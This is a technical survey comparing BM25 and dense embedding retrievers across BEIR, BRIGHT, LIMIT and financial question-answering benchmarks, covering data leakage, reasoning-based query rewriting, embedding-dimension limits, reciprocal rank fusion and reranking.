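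A stronger first stage can also reduce the benefit of later stages. Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?*, studied a reranker that averages two scores from a language model. Adding the second score consistently helped when BM25 supplied the candidates, but it made no reliable difference on seven of eight BEIR datasets when the dense model E5 supplied them.

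### Whether the test data has leaked into training

BEIR has been public since 2021, and its scores mean less for models that have already learned from it. Seven of the 18 datasets have training questions, and a model trained on those from HotpotQA is no longer zero-shot on HotpotQA, even if it never saw the test questions. General pretraining on web text can also include a test set's questions and documents by accident. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) names E5 and BGE-M3 as models whose published lists of training data show contamination. For other models, it concludes that nobody can rule out contamination, because pretraining now covers much of the public web.

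In October 2025 the AI platform Hugging Face announced the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark (RTEB), which was designed to address this problem. According to *Introducing RTEB* (2025), it launched with 20 public and 13 private datasets, covering subjects such as law, finance, health care and code. Only the maintainers can see the private datasets, and they run the models on them. A model that does much worse on the private datasets has probably overfitted to the public ones. Some models showed a notable drop at launch, but the announcement gives neither their names nor the size of the drop.

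The private datasets are an imperfect control. One of the finance sets combines new questions with FiQA, which is part of BEIR, and another comes from a published set of questions about financial tables. A model may therefore have trained on much of the text in these sets, even though the exact tests are secret. For one German law dataset, the makers used BM25 similarity to help choose the relevant documents, which brings back the bias in the labels. The public and private sets also differ in language and subject, so a drop in score may simply reflect harder questions. According to a notice on MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard, the maintainers have since temporarily removed the private column.

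Nobody has measured how much of the improvement on BEIR comes from leaked data. Leakage is unlikely to explain all of it, since the new models' lead is large and even TAS-B, trained only on MS MARCO, beat BM25 by nearly ten points on LoTTE. But a lead on BEIR does not guarantee one elsewhere. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) tested 19 retrievers on finding the patents that a given patent cites. BM25 came 13th, behind most of the embedding models but ahead of BGE-M3, which had beaten it on all five BEIR datasets above. All the scores were low, with BM25 at 0.153. They were 55% to 65% lower still for queries whose relevant patents all lay outside the benchmark's training portion. The drop was similar for all the models and largely preserved their order, so those queries may simply be harder.

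An organisation with an unfamiliar collection would therefore like to know in advance which retriever will work best on it. Khramtsova and colleagues adapted several methods from computer vision and machine learning that estimate a model's performance on new data without labels. None reliably identified the best dense retrievers, so the dependable test is still to compare retrievers on labelled questions from the collection itself.

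## BRIGHT and LIMIT: tests on which each kind of retriever fails

On BEIR, BM25 and dense retrievers often score within a few points of each other. Two later benchmarks produce much larger failures. BRIGHT, from 2024, consists of questions whose relevant documents share a principle with the question but few of its words. BM25 and most dense retrievers do badly on it. LIMIT, from 2025, consists of questions as simple as "Who likes apples?", which BM25 handles almost perfectly and the leading dense models almost always get wrong.

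### How BRIGHT works

*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) contains about 1,385 questions in twelve sets. Seven sets come from Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as biology, economics and robotics, two concern programming, and three concern mathematical theorems. The collections range from about 8,000 to 414,000 documents.

*Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes how annotators built the forum sets. They followed the links in accepted or highly rated answers and split the linked pages into passages, which count as relevant. They then searched Google for the post's title, or for keywords from a language model, and added pages on the same topic that do not meet the questioner's need. In the programming and theorem sets, the relevant document may be a page of documentation or a solved problem that uses the same method.

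This procedure puts BM25 at a disadvantage. The wrong passages came from a search for the question's title, so they tend to share its words, while someone who already knew the answer chose the relevant ones. Several BEIR datasets are instead biased in favor of BM25. BRIGHT's labels are also incomplete, so a useful passage that nobody linked counts as wrong.

In an invented example, someone asks, "Why do tomato seedlings from my windowsill fall over when I plant them outdoors?" The relevant passage explains that stems bent by wind grow short and thick, a response called thigmomorphogenesis, which plants in still air lack. A competing passage is about when to plant tomato seedlings outdoors. In a collection of a million passages, "plant" might have a rarity weight of 3.9, "outdoor" 5.3, "tomato" 6.2 and "seedling" 6.9. If both passages are of average length and contain each matching word once,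 BM25 gives the competing passage a score of 22.3 and the relevant passage, which shares only "plant" with the question, a score of 3.9.

Now suppose a language model first reasons about the question, and its reply is used as the search query. The reply repeats the question and adds that indoor plants get no wind, that their stems never bend, and that botanists call the missing response thigmomorphogenesis. The relevant passage gains matches on "wind" (4.6), "stem" (5.3), "bend" (5.3) and "thigmomorphogenesis" (10.8), while the guide gains a match only on "indoor" (5.3).

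| Search text | Passage on stem growth | Planting guide |
|---|---|---|
| Question as written | 3.9 | 22.3 |
| Question with the model's reasoning | 29.9 | 27.6 |

The method depends on a good guess. If the model guessed overwatering, BM25 would return passages about overwatering, and the reader would receive convincing support for a wrong answer.

### Reasoning before the search

Su and colleagues let retrievers search with a language model's reasoning instead of the question. The table gives nDCG@10 scores from the benchmark's leaderboard, averaged over the twelve sets, on a 100-point scale.

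| Retriever | Question as written | With GPT-4's reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.5 | 27.0 | 12.5 |
| BGE large v1.5 | 13.7 | 22.0 | 8.3 |
| Instructor XL | 18.9 | 26.9 | 8.0 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 17.9 | 23.3 | 5.4 |
| GritLM 7B | 21.0 | 24.5 | 3.5 |
| GTE Qwen1.5 7B | 22.5 | 24.8 | 2.3 |

With the questions as written, the best dense model in the table led BM25 by eight points. SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which led the general MTEB leaderboard at the time with 59.0, scored 18.3. With GPT-4's reasoning, BM25 had the highest score and gained the most, because its main problem was that the questions shared too few words with the relevant documents, and the reasoning supplied the missing words. The quality of the reasoning also mattered, as BM25 scored 26.8 with reasoning from Claude 3 Opus, 23.9 with Gemini 1.0 Pro and 19.4 with the much smaller GritLM.

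*Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, a 2026 replication, found that the BM25 baseline in this comparison applies BM25's weighting to the question as well as to the documents. When the question is a long forum post, each repetition of a word therefore adds to its weight, but by less each time. Scores from ordinary BM25 software may differ.

Reranking helped less than better search text. Reordering BM25's first 100 results with GPT-4 raised its score only from 14.5 to 17.0, and MiniLM, a small reranker, lowered it to 8.3. MiniLM also lowered the score of Google's Gecko embeddings from 20.0 to 9.2, perhaps because it promoted passages that merely shared the question's topic.

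Some of the gain from reasoning may come from memorization. The forum posts are public, so a language model may have seen the accepted answer in training and may reproduce its terms. That would still help someone asking the same question, but the benefit for a company's private problems would be smaller than the measured gain.

Like BEIR, BRIGHT mainly measures ranking, but Su and colleagues also found that a language model answered the questions better when given documents from their best retriever.

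### Retrievers trained to reason, and search agents

A dense model can also learn some of this during training. ReasonIR-8B, a retriever from Meta, the University of Washington and others, trained on synthetic data. For each document, a language model wrote a difficult question and a plausible but unhelpful passage. ReasonIR-8B scores 24.4 without rewriting the question, according to a table kept by the online community GoMate, but it failed the foil test of Fayyaz and colleagues.

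*TongSearch-QR* (2025) trains the query rewriter instead of the retriever. It uses reinforcement learning to teach a small language model to reason about the question, and BM25 searches with the model's output. The 7-billion-parameter model brought BM25's score to 27.9, slightly above the 27.0 that BM25 reached with GPT-4.

| System | Date | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Seed1.5-Embedding, question as written | May 2025 | 27.2 |
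| BM25 with GPT-4's reasoning, reranked by the reasoning model QwQ | May 2025 | 37.8 |
| ReasonIR, reranked by the reasoning model Rank-R1 | May 2025 | 38.8 |
| XRR2, from the company Jataware | June 2025 | 40.3 |
| NeMo, a search agent | 2026 | 52.9 |
| RARG+, a search agent | 2026 | 53.4 |

By mid-2025 the best systems combined a first-stage search with a reranker that reasons about each candidate. The first stage mattered less by then. After reranking, BM25 with GPT-4's reasoning scored one point below ReasonIR, though the two used different rerankers.

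The two 2026 scores come from *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), which presents RARG+. Both agents, NeMo and RARG+, use the language model GPT-5.4-mini and search repeatedly, choosing each step after seeing earlier results. NeMo retrieves 20 full documents per search and relies on the language model to rerank them. RARG+ uses relevance scores to guide which parts of the collection the agent examines. It scores only half a point higher than NeMo. Since the 2025 systems used older language models, the thirteen-point increase can't be attributed to the agents' design alone.

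### LIMIT: who likes quokkas?

The questions in LIMIT need no reasoning. For *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) wrote 50,000 short documents, each listing things an invented person likes, as in "Ovid Rahm likes Quokkas and Rabbits". The actual documents list up to about 50 things each, from a pool of 1,850. Each of the 1,000 questions names one thing that exactly two people like.

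The test is hard because a retriever must be able to return almost any two of 46 documents together. These documents, one per person, are the only relevant ones. They form 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs, and nearly every pair is the right result for some question. Each question therefore shares one of its two documents with about 85 other questions. A smaller version of the test contains only these 46 documents.

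| Retriever | Numbers per vector | Recall@2, 46 documents (%) | Recall@2, 50,000 documents (%) | Recall@100, 50,000 documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | 97.8 | 85.7 | 93.6 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 83.5 | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| Promptriever 8B | 4,096 | 54.3 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GritLM 7B | 4,096 | 38.4 | 2.4 | 12.9 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 33.7 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 29.5 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
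| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 19.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Snowflake Arctic L | 1,024 | 19.4 | 0.4 | 3.3 |

Picking two of the 46 documents at random would give a recall of 4.3%. The single-vector models do better than that, and they improve with vector size. Gemini's embeddings score 4.2%, about chance, when cut to two dimensions, and 14.6% with 256. Scores on ordinary benchmarks don't predict scores on LIMIT, since Qwen3 has the highest BEIR score of the six models and nearly the lowest on LIMIT.

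BM25's small error comes from splitting multi-word names into separate words. When Weller and colleagues treated each liked thing as one unit in a similar word-weighting formula, it found every relevant document.

### Why a fixed vector size limits the results

Weller and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. Embedding models usually scale every vector to length 1, so two-dimensional vectors all lie on a circle. Suppose four documents lie at north (0, 1), east (1, 0), south (0, −1) and west (−1, 0). A question pointing north-east, (0.71, 0.71), has a dot product of 0.71 with north and east and −0.71 with the others, so the top two results are north and east. Questions pointing in the other three diagonal directions return the other pairs of neighbours.

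No question returns north and south together. Their scores are always negatives of each other, so one of them is zero or less. The same is true of east and west, so one of those scores is zero or more. North and south therefore can't both outrank east and west, and the same argument rules out returning east and west together. Only four of the six pairs are possible, however the retriever is trained.

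Adding a third number to each vector solves the problem. North becomes (0, 0.8, 0.6), south (0, −0.8, 0.6), east (0.8, 0, −0.6) and west (−0.8, 0, −0.6). The question (0, 0, 1) now gives north and south a score of 0.6 and east and west a score of −0.6, and the four neighbouring pairs remain possible.

The general version uses a table *A* with a row for each question and a column for each document, containing 1 where the document is relevant and 0 elsewhere. A retriever with *d* numbers per vector produces a table of scores of the same shape. The rank of that table, which is the number of rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding, is at most *d*. Replacing each 0 in *A* by −1 gives 2*A* − 1. The sign rank of this new table, written rank<sub>±</sub>, is the lowest rank of any table whose entries have the same signs. If *d*\* is the smallest vector size that ranks every relevant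 document above every irrelevant one, then

$$\operatorname{rank}_{\pm}(2A-1)-1\;\le\;d^{*}\;\le\;\operatorname{rank}_{\pm}(2A-1)$$

The right-hand side holds because a table with the correct signs scores relevant documents above zero and the rest below it. For the left-hand side, we can start with any score table that ranks relevant documents above irrelevant ones and subtract from each row a threshold between its relevant and irrelevant scores. This makes the signs correct and raises the rank by at most one. Since sign rank can be arbitrarily high, every vector size is too small for some retrieval task.

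Weller and colleagues tested how many documents vectors of a given size can handle. They gave every document and every question its own vector and trained the vectors directly on the answer key, without using any text. In the answer key, every pair of documents was the right result for one question. They added documents until training could no longer get every pair right. This "free embedding" is a best case, because a real model has to compute its vectors from text.

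| Numbers per vector | Most documents handled |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 12 | 47 |
| 32 | 296 |
| 45 | 626 |

They fitted a curve to these results and extended it to 4 million documents for vectors of 1,024 numbers and 250 million for 4,096, a long extrapolation from vectors of 45. But the experiment shows that 12 numbers per vector are enough for LIMIT's 46 documents, so a model with 4,096 should have far more than it needs.

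### Objections to the geometric explanation

The sign rank of the all-pairs table is small. Mathematicians proved in 1985 that if each question has at most *k* relevant documents, the sign rank is at most about 2*k*, however large the collection. *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for the common similarity measures. For LIMIT, where *k* is 2, about five numbers per vector would be enough. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that vector size alone can't explain the failures.

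In a revised version, Weller and colleagues accepted the 1985 result and argued instead that a solution with five numbers may separate right documents from wrong ones by a difference in score too small for any computer to store. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that for 50,000 documents, the known construction guarantees a difference of only about 7 × 10<sup>−21</sup>, while ordinary 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits.

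The revised bound therefore requires a margin *m*: relevant documents must score at least *m* and all others at most −*m*. For *n* documents,

$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/m)}$$

With unit-length vectors, the largest possible margin is about 1/(2√*k*), or 0.35 for pairs. For 50,000 documents the formula then gives 20.9 / 1.34, so each vector needs at least 16 numbers. If every set of 100 documents had to be a possible result, each vector would need at least 236. Bangachev and colleagues proved that the number needed for the largest margin is somewhat higher and grows in proportion to *k* ln(*n*/*k*). For a given *k*, it grows only with the logarithm of the collection size, which helps explain why vectors of about a thousand numbers work for very large collections.

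They also found that the free-embedding results depend on the training loss. Weller and colleagues used the usual contrastive loss, but a sigmoid loss, which treats each question–document pair as a separate yes-or-no decision, succeeded with much smaller vectors. The largest collection found for each vector size therefore depends partly on the training method.

*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, October 2026) tests real document vectors. It keeps a model's document vectors fixed and, for each test question, uses the answer key to search directly for a question vector that ranks the relevant documents first. If such a vector exists, the document vectors are not the obstacle. The paper compares the scores of these best-case vectors with those of the model's own question encoder, before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the share of relevant documents found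 when the retriever returns exactly as many documents as are relevant. The BRIGHT figures are averages over its twelve sets.

| System | LIMIT, before | LIMIT, fine-tuned | BRIGHT, before | BRIGHT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.917 | – | 0.092 | – |
| DistilBERT, 768 numbers | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 4B, 2,560 numbers | 0.015 | 0.068 | 0.098 | 0.245 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.525 | 0.998 | 0.075 | 0.176 |
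| Best question vectors for Qwen3's documents | 1.000 | – | 0.981 | – |

On LIMIT, suitable question vectors exist for every question, even with DistilBERT's small document vectors, but the encoder doesn't produce them. Fine-tuned Qwen3 found all the documents for its training questions but only 6.8% for new ones, although every relevant document had appeared in training. The existence of suitable vectors may overstate what a retriever can achieve, because finding them relies on the answer key and doesn't show that any network could compute them from the words of a question. Wikum and colleagues add that a different fine-tuning method might do better.

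They also proved that a task can be hard to learn even when a small network could perform it perfectly. In the task they constructed, changing one keyword can match a question to entirely different documents. Any method that learns only from averages over the training data, as standard training roughly does, would need exponentially many averages to learn it. The task is contrived, and a method that examines individual examples solves it quickly.

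*The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a similar view of LIMIT after testing a training method designed to make better use of the vector space. The method scored 3.7% in recall@100, slightly below ordinary models at about 4.5%. This result fits the idea that vector size doesn't cause the low scores, but it is weak evidence, since a method can fail for many reasons.

### Artificial data, fine-tuning and multiple vectors

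LIMIT is artificial in two ways. Real questions rarely require so many combinations. In the Natural Questions test set, for example, no two questions share a relevant document. LIMIT's questions also repeat the documents' words exactly, which is ideal for BM25. When Weller and colleagues replaced the things people like in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, below the scores of most single-vector models. Qwen3's fell by 39%. BM25's success on LIMIT depends on exact wording, though names, product codes and statute numbers often recur exactly in real collections.

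Weller and colleagues fine-tuned a dense model to test whether such models fail only because they lack training on this kind of text. Training on similar questions about other things raised its recall@10 from near zero to 2.8%, while training on the test questions themselves raised it to 99.8%. The model could memorise which people belong to which question but did not learn a rule that works for new questions.

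Multi-vector models such as ColBERT learned LIMIT's matching rule. They match individual words, so a query about one of the 50 things a person likes can still produce a strong match, whereas a single vector has to keep all 50 distinguishable. Fine-tuning raised GTE-ModernColBERT's score on LIMIT from 0.525 to 0.998.

*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) considers whether a single vector could replace a set of small vectors if it were as long as all of them combined. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, answered this question for ranking by constructing tasks that need exponentially large single vectors but only moderately sized sets of vectors. On ANDOR, their benchmark based on the proof, fine-tuning barely improved single-vector models but substantially improved multi-vector models. *NeoMME* (2026)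 cautions that such constructions do not show that multi-vector retrieval is better on every task. On BRIGHT, the fine-tuned ColBERT model found fewer relevant documents than fine-tuned Qwen3.

### Training data and vector size as separate causes

A dense retriever can do badly because its training data did not resemble the task, or because one vector of its size can't represent the required results. Only the first is a domain problem. Failures on LIMIT are not "out of domain", because its vocabulary is everyday English and training on near-identical questions hardly helps. The tests by Wikum and colleagues suggest that these failures come from the difficulty of learning to pick out one detail from a vector that summarises many, rather than from vector size.

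Training data clearly affects performance on BRIGHT. Fine-tuning raised the share of relevant documents that Qwen3 retrieved from 0.098 to 0.245. Nearly half of the gain came from questions about one programming language, Pony, where the share rose from 0.004 to 0.790. The Pony collection is small and each question has about 20 relevant documents, so the same pages probably recur across many questions. On most of the other sets, the model learned its training questions almost perfectly but improved much less on new ones. Each set had only 53 to 135 training questions, so more data might help.

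Vector size may matter when a question has hundreds of relevant documents. The median on TREC-COVID is 529. Even the best question vectors that Wikum and colleagues found there recovered 49% of the relevant documents with DistilBERT's 768-dimensional vectors and 74% with Qwen3's 2,560-dimensional ones. However, the two models differ in more than vector size, and the test had only 15 questions. Qwen3's own encoder reached 47% after fine-tuning, so better question vectors could still have recovered more documents without larger vectors.

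## Financial reports: company names, dates and tables

Company reports are full of names, years and labels that either match a question exactly or do not, which is the kind of detail LIMIT tests. The reports also resemble one another. Companies publish their net revenue every year in much the same words, so a retriever may find a passage about net revenue but from the wrong company or year. Both points seem to favour BM25, but the results are mixed. BM25 beat one of OpenAI's dense models on a large set of financial questions, while dense retrieval won on other financial collections, in one case with more than twice BM25's score.

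### T²-RAGBench

*T²-RAGBench* (Strich, Isgorur et al., 2025) contains 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents, drawn from three older question sets, FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-DQA. Each document is an excerpt of about 920 tokens from a company's report and includes both text and a table. Every answer is a number. In the older sets, the reader received the right excerpt along with the question, so a question could be as vague as "what is the growth rate in net revenue from 2010 to 2011?" Strich and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite every question so that only one document fits, for example by adding the company and the year. Financial experts who checked samples judged that 11.8% of the original questions had a single answer, compared with 93% of the rewritten ones.

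Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026) compared ten retrieval methods on this benchmark in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*. They indexed each document whole. Their dense retriever was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, with 3,072-dimensional vectors and exact search. Each question has one correct document, so recall@5 is the share of questions with that document in the top five results.

| Method | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@20 |
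|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.248 | 0.587 | 0.798 |
| BM25 | 0.293 | 0.644 | 0.797 |
| BM25 and dense, fused | 0.308 | 0.695 | 0.877 |
| Fused, with a summary added to each document | 0.327 | 0.717 | 0.887 |
| Fused, then reranked | 0.472 | 0.816 | – |

BM25 leads the dense model by 5.7 points at five results, but the two are level at twenty. The dense model often retrieves the right document but ranks others above it, perhaps the same table from another year or company.

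BM25 could probably do better than this. Akarsu and colleagues used the Python library rank_bm25 and split the text only at spaces, so "Entergy" and "Entergy's" count as different words. In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) found that the same library scored 0.01 to 0.20 lower in nDCG@10 than Anserini, the standard research software, on seven BEIR collections.

### Reciprocal rank fusion

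BM25 scores and vector similarities are on different scales, so adding them directly makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) avoids the problem by using only the positions in the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RRF}(d)=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{k+r_i(d)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>*(*d*) is the rank of document *d* in list *i*, and *k* is a constant, usually 60, unrelated to the *k* in recall@*k*. A document missing from a list gets no score from that list.

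One question in the benchmark asks for the accrued compensation of Jabil Circuit, an electronics manufacturer, in August 2018. Suppose each retriever returns three documents:

| Document (invented lists) | BM25 rank | Dense rank | RRF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabil's accrued expenses (the right one) | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320 |
| Jabil's executive pay | 1 | – | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| Another company's accrued expenses | – | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
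| The same company, a year earlier | – | 2 | 1/62 = 0.0161 |
| Jabil's pension plans | 3 | – | 1/63 = 0.0159 |

The right document comes first although neither retriever ranked it first. BM25 favoured the right company, the dense retriever favoured the right subject, and only this document had both.

RRF can also rank a good result too low when only one retriever finds it, because it strongly favors documents found by both. With *k* = 60, any document in the first 61 places of both lists outscores one that is first in one list and missing from the other, because 2/121 is more than 1/61. With *k* = 10, this is true only of documents in the first 11 places of both lists. On T²-RAGBench, lowering *k* to 10 raised recall@5 from 0.695 to 0.716, and averaging the two retrievers' scores with equal weights instead gave 0.726.

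The right document was not in the first five results of the fused list for 31.1% of questions. In 29% of those cases, or about 9% of all questions, BM25 or the dense retriever alone had the document in its first five, and fusion moved it below fifth place.

Chauhan and Agarwal call such losses the fusion tax and find that they depend on how evenly matched the retrievers are. The retrievers are unevenly matched on FiQA, the finance set in BEIR, where the dense model BGE-small scored 0.385 and BM25 scored 0.236. RRF scored 0.367, worse than the dense model alone, and lowered the score on 30.4% of questions while raising it on 26.9%. A weighted sum of scores with 70% of the weight on the dense model reached 0.409. Across their seven collections, RRF beat the dense model alone only on the two where BM25 was about as good.

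### Reranking and added summaries

The largest gain on T²-RAGBench came when Akarsu and colleagues reranked the first 50 documents of the fused list with Cohere Rerank v4.0 Pro, a commercial model. This raised recall@5 from 0.695 to 0.816. Reranking takes about 46,000 tokens per question, or 1.06 billion for all 23,088 questions. Akarsu and colleagues estimate about an hour for the whole benchmark at 300,000 tokens a minute, but 1.06 billion tokens would take about 59 hours at that rate.

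Their test of how many candidates to rerank gave another odd result. With 20 candidates, recall@5 was only 0.458, far below that of the fused list without reranking. They say the right document is often missing from such a short list, but in their main results it was among the first 20 for 87.7% of questions. An error in the test seems more likely.

Not every reranker helps with financial tables. When Strich and colleagues added MiniLM, the small reranker that also lowered scores on BRIGHT, recall@3 fell from 39.8% to 33.0%. MiniLM was trained on MS MARCO's web searches, while Cohere had tested its reranker on financial retrieval before releasing it.

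Contextual retrieval, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a cheaper improvement made before any question arrives. A language model writes a short summary of each piece of text, and the system puts the summary in front of the text before indexing it. Akarsu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write two or three sentences on each document's main topics and entities. This raised recall@5 from 0.587 to 0.615 for dense retrieval and from 0.695 to 0.717 for the fused list. The method may help more when a system splits reports into pieces, because a table cut out of a report often lacks the company's name. This test used whole excerpts, so there was less missing context to restore.

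Adding text to the question was less useful. In HyDE, a language model writes a passage that answers the question, and the dense retriever searches for documents similar to it. Recall@5 fell from 0.587 to 0.544, probably because the passages contain invented figures.

### From documents to answers

Akarsu and colleagues then gave the first five documents to a reader model. They scored its answers by "number match", which accepts a number within 1% of the reference and ignores differences in sign or by a power of ten. An answer of 12.5 therefore matches a reference of 0.125.

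| Documents given to the reader | Recall@5 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.644 | 0.251 | not tested |
| Dense | 0.587 | 0.257 | not tested |
| Fused | 0.695 | 0.282 | 0.346 |
| The right document | 1 | 0.350 | 0.403 |

BM25 found more of the right documents than the dense model, but GPT-4.1-mini answered slightly better with the dense model's results. The 0.6-point difference in answer scores may be due to chance. The answer tests did not include the reranked list, which had by far the best recall. GPT-5.4 was tested only on the fused list and the right document, so it is unknown how BM25 compares with dense retrieval for a stronger reader.

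The fused list gained 10.8 points over the dense model in recall but only 2.5 in answers, mostly because of the reader's own mistakes. If GPT-4.1-mini is right 35% of the time when the right document is among the five, those questions contribute 0.695 × 0.35 = 0.243 to the fused list's score. The other 0.039 must come from the 30.5% of questions without the right document, so the reader is right on about 13% of them. That is plausible, because reports repeat earlier years' figures and another document may contain the number. Under this assumption, each extra point of recall adds only 0.35 − 0.13 = 0.22 points to the answers.

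The same rates predict 0.258 for the dense model, almost exactly its measured score, and 0.271 for BM25, which scored only 0.251. BM25's wrong documents may be more harmful than the dense model's. A document with the right company and line item but the wrong year shares most of the question's words and gives the reader a convincing wrong number.

### Why the ceiling is so low

When given the right document, GPT-4.1-mini answered 35.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 40.3%. In the original benchmark, the older models Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B reached 72.7% and 73.7% in the same condition. (Akarsu and colleagues quote the original range as 72% to 79%.) Both evaluations use the same scoring rule, so the gap probably comes from the prompts.

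Many of the questions require a calculation, such as a growth rate. Strich and colleagues prompt the model to list its reasoning steps, write a formula and then compute the result, and they include several worked examples in the prompt. Akarsu and colleagues ask for "just the number", which leaves the model no room to write out intermediate steps.

Their prompt also tells the reader to use only the context and to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the context is not enough. Strich and colleagues print six sample questions with their documents, and in three of them the document never names the company in the question. One question is about Microchip Technology, but its document refers only to "the Company" and names two firms the company bought. A careful reader could reasonably decline to answer. Akarsu and colleagues do not report how many of the failures were refusals and how many were wrong numbers,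 though the difference matters to an investor.

Better prompting makes retrieval more valuable. With the original prompt, replacing dense retrieval with hybrid retrieval raised recall@3 from 39.8% to 49.4% and Llama's correct answers from 35.8% to 40.9%, a gain of about half a point in correct answers for each point of recall.

### Questions written with the page in view

BM25's lead on T²-RAGBench depends on the rewritten questions. Llama rewrote them from a prompt that contained the right document, the company's name and the report's year, with instructions to refer to details that make sense only in that document. It often copied the document's wording. The vague question about net revenue growth became one about Entergy, an electricity company, that also mentions the "mark-to-market tax settlement sharing" and "retail electric price" adjustments, both of which are rows in the table that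 holds the answer. A question about Union Pacific's free cash flow gained a definition, "less cash used in investing activities and dividends paid", that appears word for word in the document.

Only someone who has seen the page could write such questions. Like SQuAD's questions, they suit BM25 because their writers had the passage in front of them.

The three subsets fit this explanation. Rewriting lengthened FinQA's questions the most, from 21 to 39 tokens on average, and BM25's lead over the dense model is largest there, at 11.8 points in recall@5. ConvFinQA draws on the same kind of reports, but its questions grew only from 18 to 31 tokens, and BM25's lead is 4.2 points. TAT-DQA's questions grew by a similar amount, and the lead is 1.7 points. Three subsets are too few to prove the connection, and they differ in other ways.

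### FinDER

*FINDER* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,703 questions that people asked without the answer in view, taken from a search service for hedge fund analysts, portfolio managers and investment bankers. A typical question is "Recent CAGR in MS trading revenue", where CAGR is the compound annual growth rate and MS is Morgan Stanley. About 90% of the questions contain at least three technical terms or abbreviations. An investment bank analyst and an accountant marked the passages that answer each question in the latest annual reports of 490 large American companies.

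Choi and colleagues split the reports into paragraphs. For a tenth of the questions, they retrieved ten paragraphs per question and had a language model judge how much of the marked evidence these covered (context recall). Financial experts spelled out the jargon in another sample of 500 questions, and the last two columns compare precision, the quality of the retrieved paragraphs, before and after this change.

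| Retriever | Context recall | Precision, original wording | Precision, jargon spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Multilingual E5 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 21.0 |
| GTE large | 17.8 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 26.0 | 25.7 | 33.9 |

Every dense model beat BM25, and E5-Mistral's context recall was more than twice BM25's. Spelling out jargon raised BM25's precision by only 2.3 points and E5-Mistral's by 8.2, so jargon does not explain BM25's deficit. Clear wording helps BM25 much less than using the document's own words.

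Choi and colleagues tested answers with only one retriever, E5-Mistral. GPT-o1's correctness score was 10.1 without any context, 33.0 with the ten paragraphs E5-Mistral retrieved and 68.1 with the right section of the report. BM25 had lower recall, so its paragraphs would presumably have led to a lower score.

Wu and Lin (2026) found in *Evidence-Unit Fairness and the Limits of Query-Adaptive Sparse-Dense Fusion* that the dense lead disappears when both retrievers are given the same text. A simple split of the reports into tables and paragraphs produces very large units. In 46.2% of the cases they checked, the evidence began at or after the 512th word, beyond what their dense model could read, while BM25 could search the whole unit. They therefore cut the reports into 354,501 windows of 160 words. BM25 then had a marked passage in its first ten results for 13.9% of references and the dense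 model for 14.2%. RRF reached 18.9% and an equal-weight sum of scores 18.0%, which agrees with Chauhan and Agarwal's finding that RRF works best when the retrievers are equally good.

The most likely reason for the tie is that Wu and Lin used E5-small, a far smaller model than E5-Mistral, though they also scored the results differently.

### Tables

Tables are hard for both kinds of retriever. In 71% of the cases where the fused list failed on T²-RAGBench, neither BM25 nor the dense model had the right document in its top five. Akarsu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort 100 failures by cause, and it attributed 73 to table structure. "Net income" may label a row and "2019" a column, with dozens of numbers between them. An embedding model trained on sentences has had little exposure to text like that. BM25 can match both terms, but they also appear in thousands of other reports.

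In *Adaptation of Embedding Models to Financial Filings via LLM Distillation* (2025), a dense model got better at finding business figures in tables after training on company filings. It improved on quarterly and other shorter reports, but not on annual ones.

Splitting a report can make the answer impossible to find. Wu and Lin describe a question about a company's ratio of overheads to sales where the marked window contained the financial statement's title but none of its figures. Some splitting is unavoidable, though, because the reports in FinanceBench, another set of questions about company filings, average 143 pages (El Bachyr, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering*).

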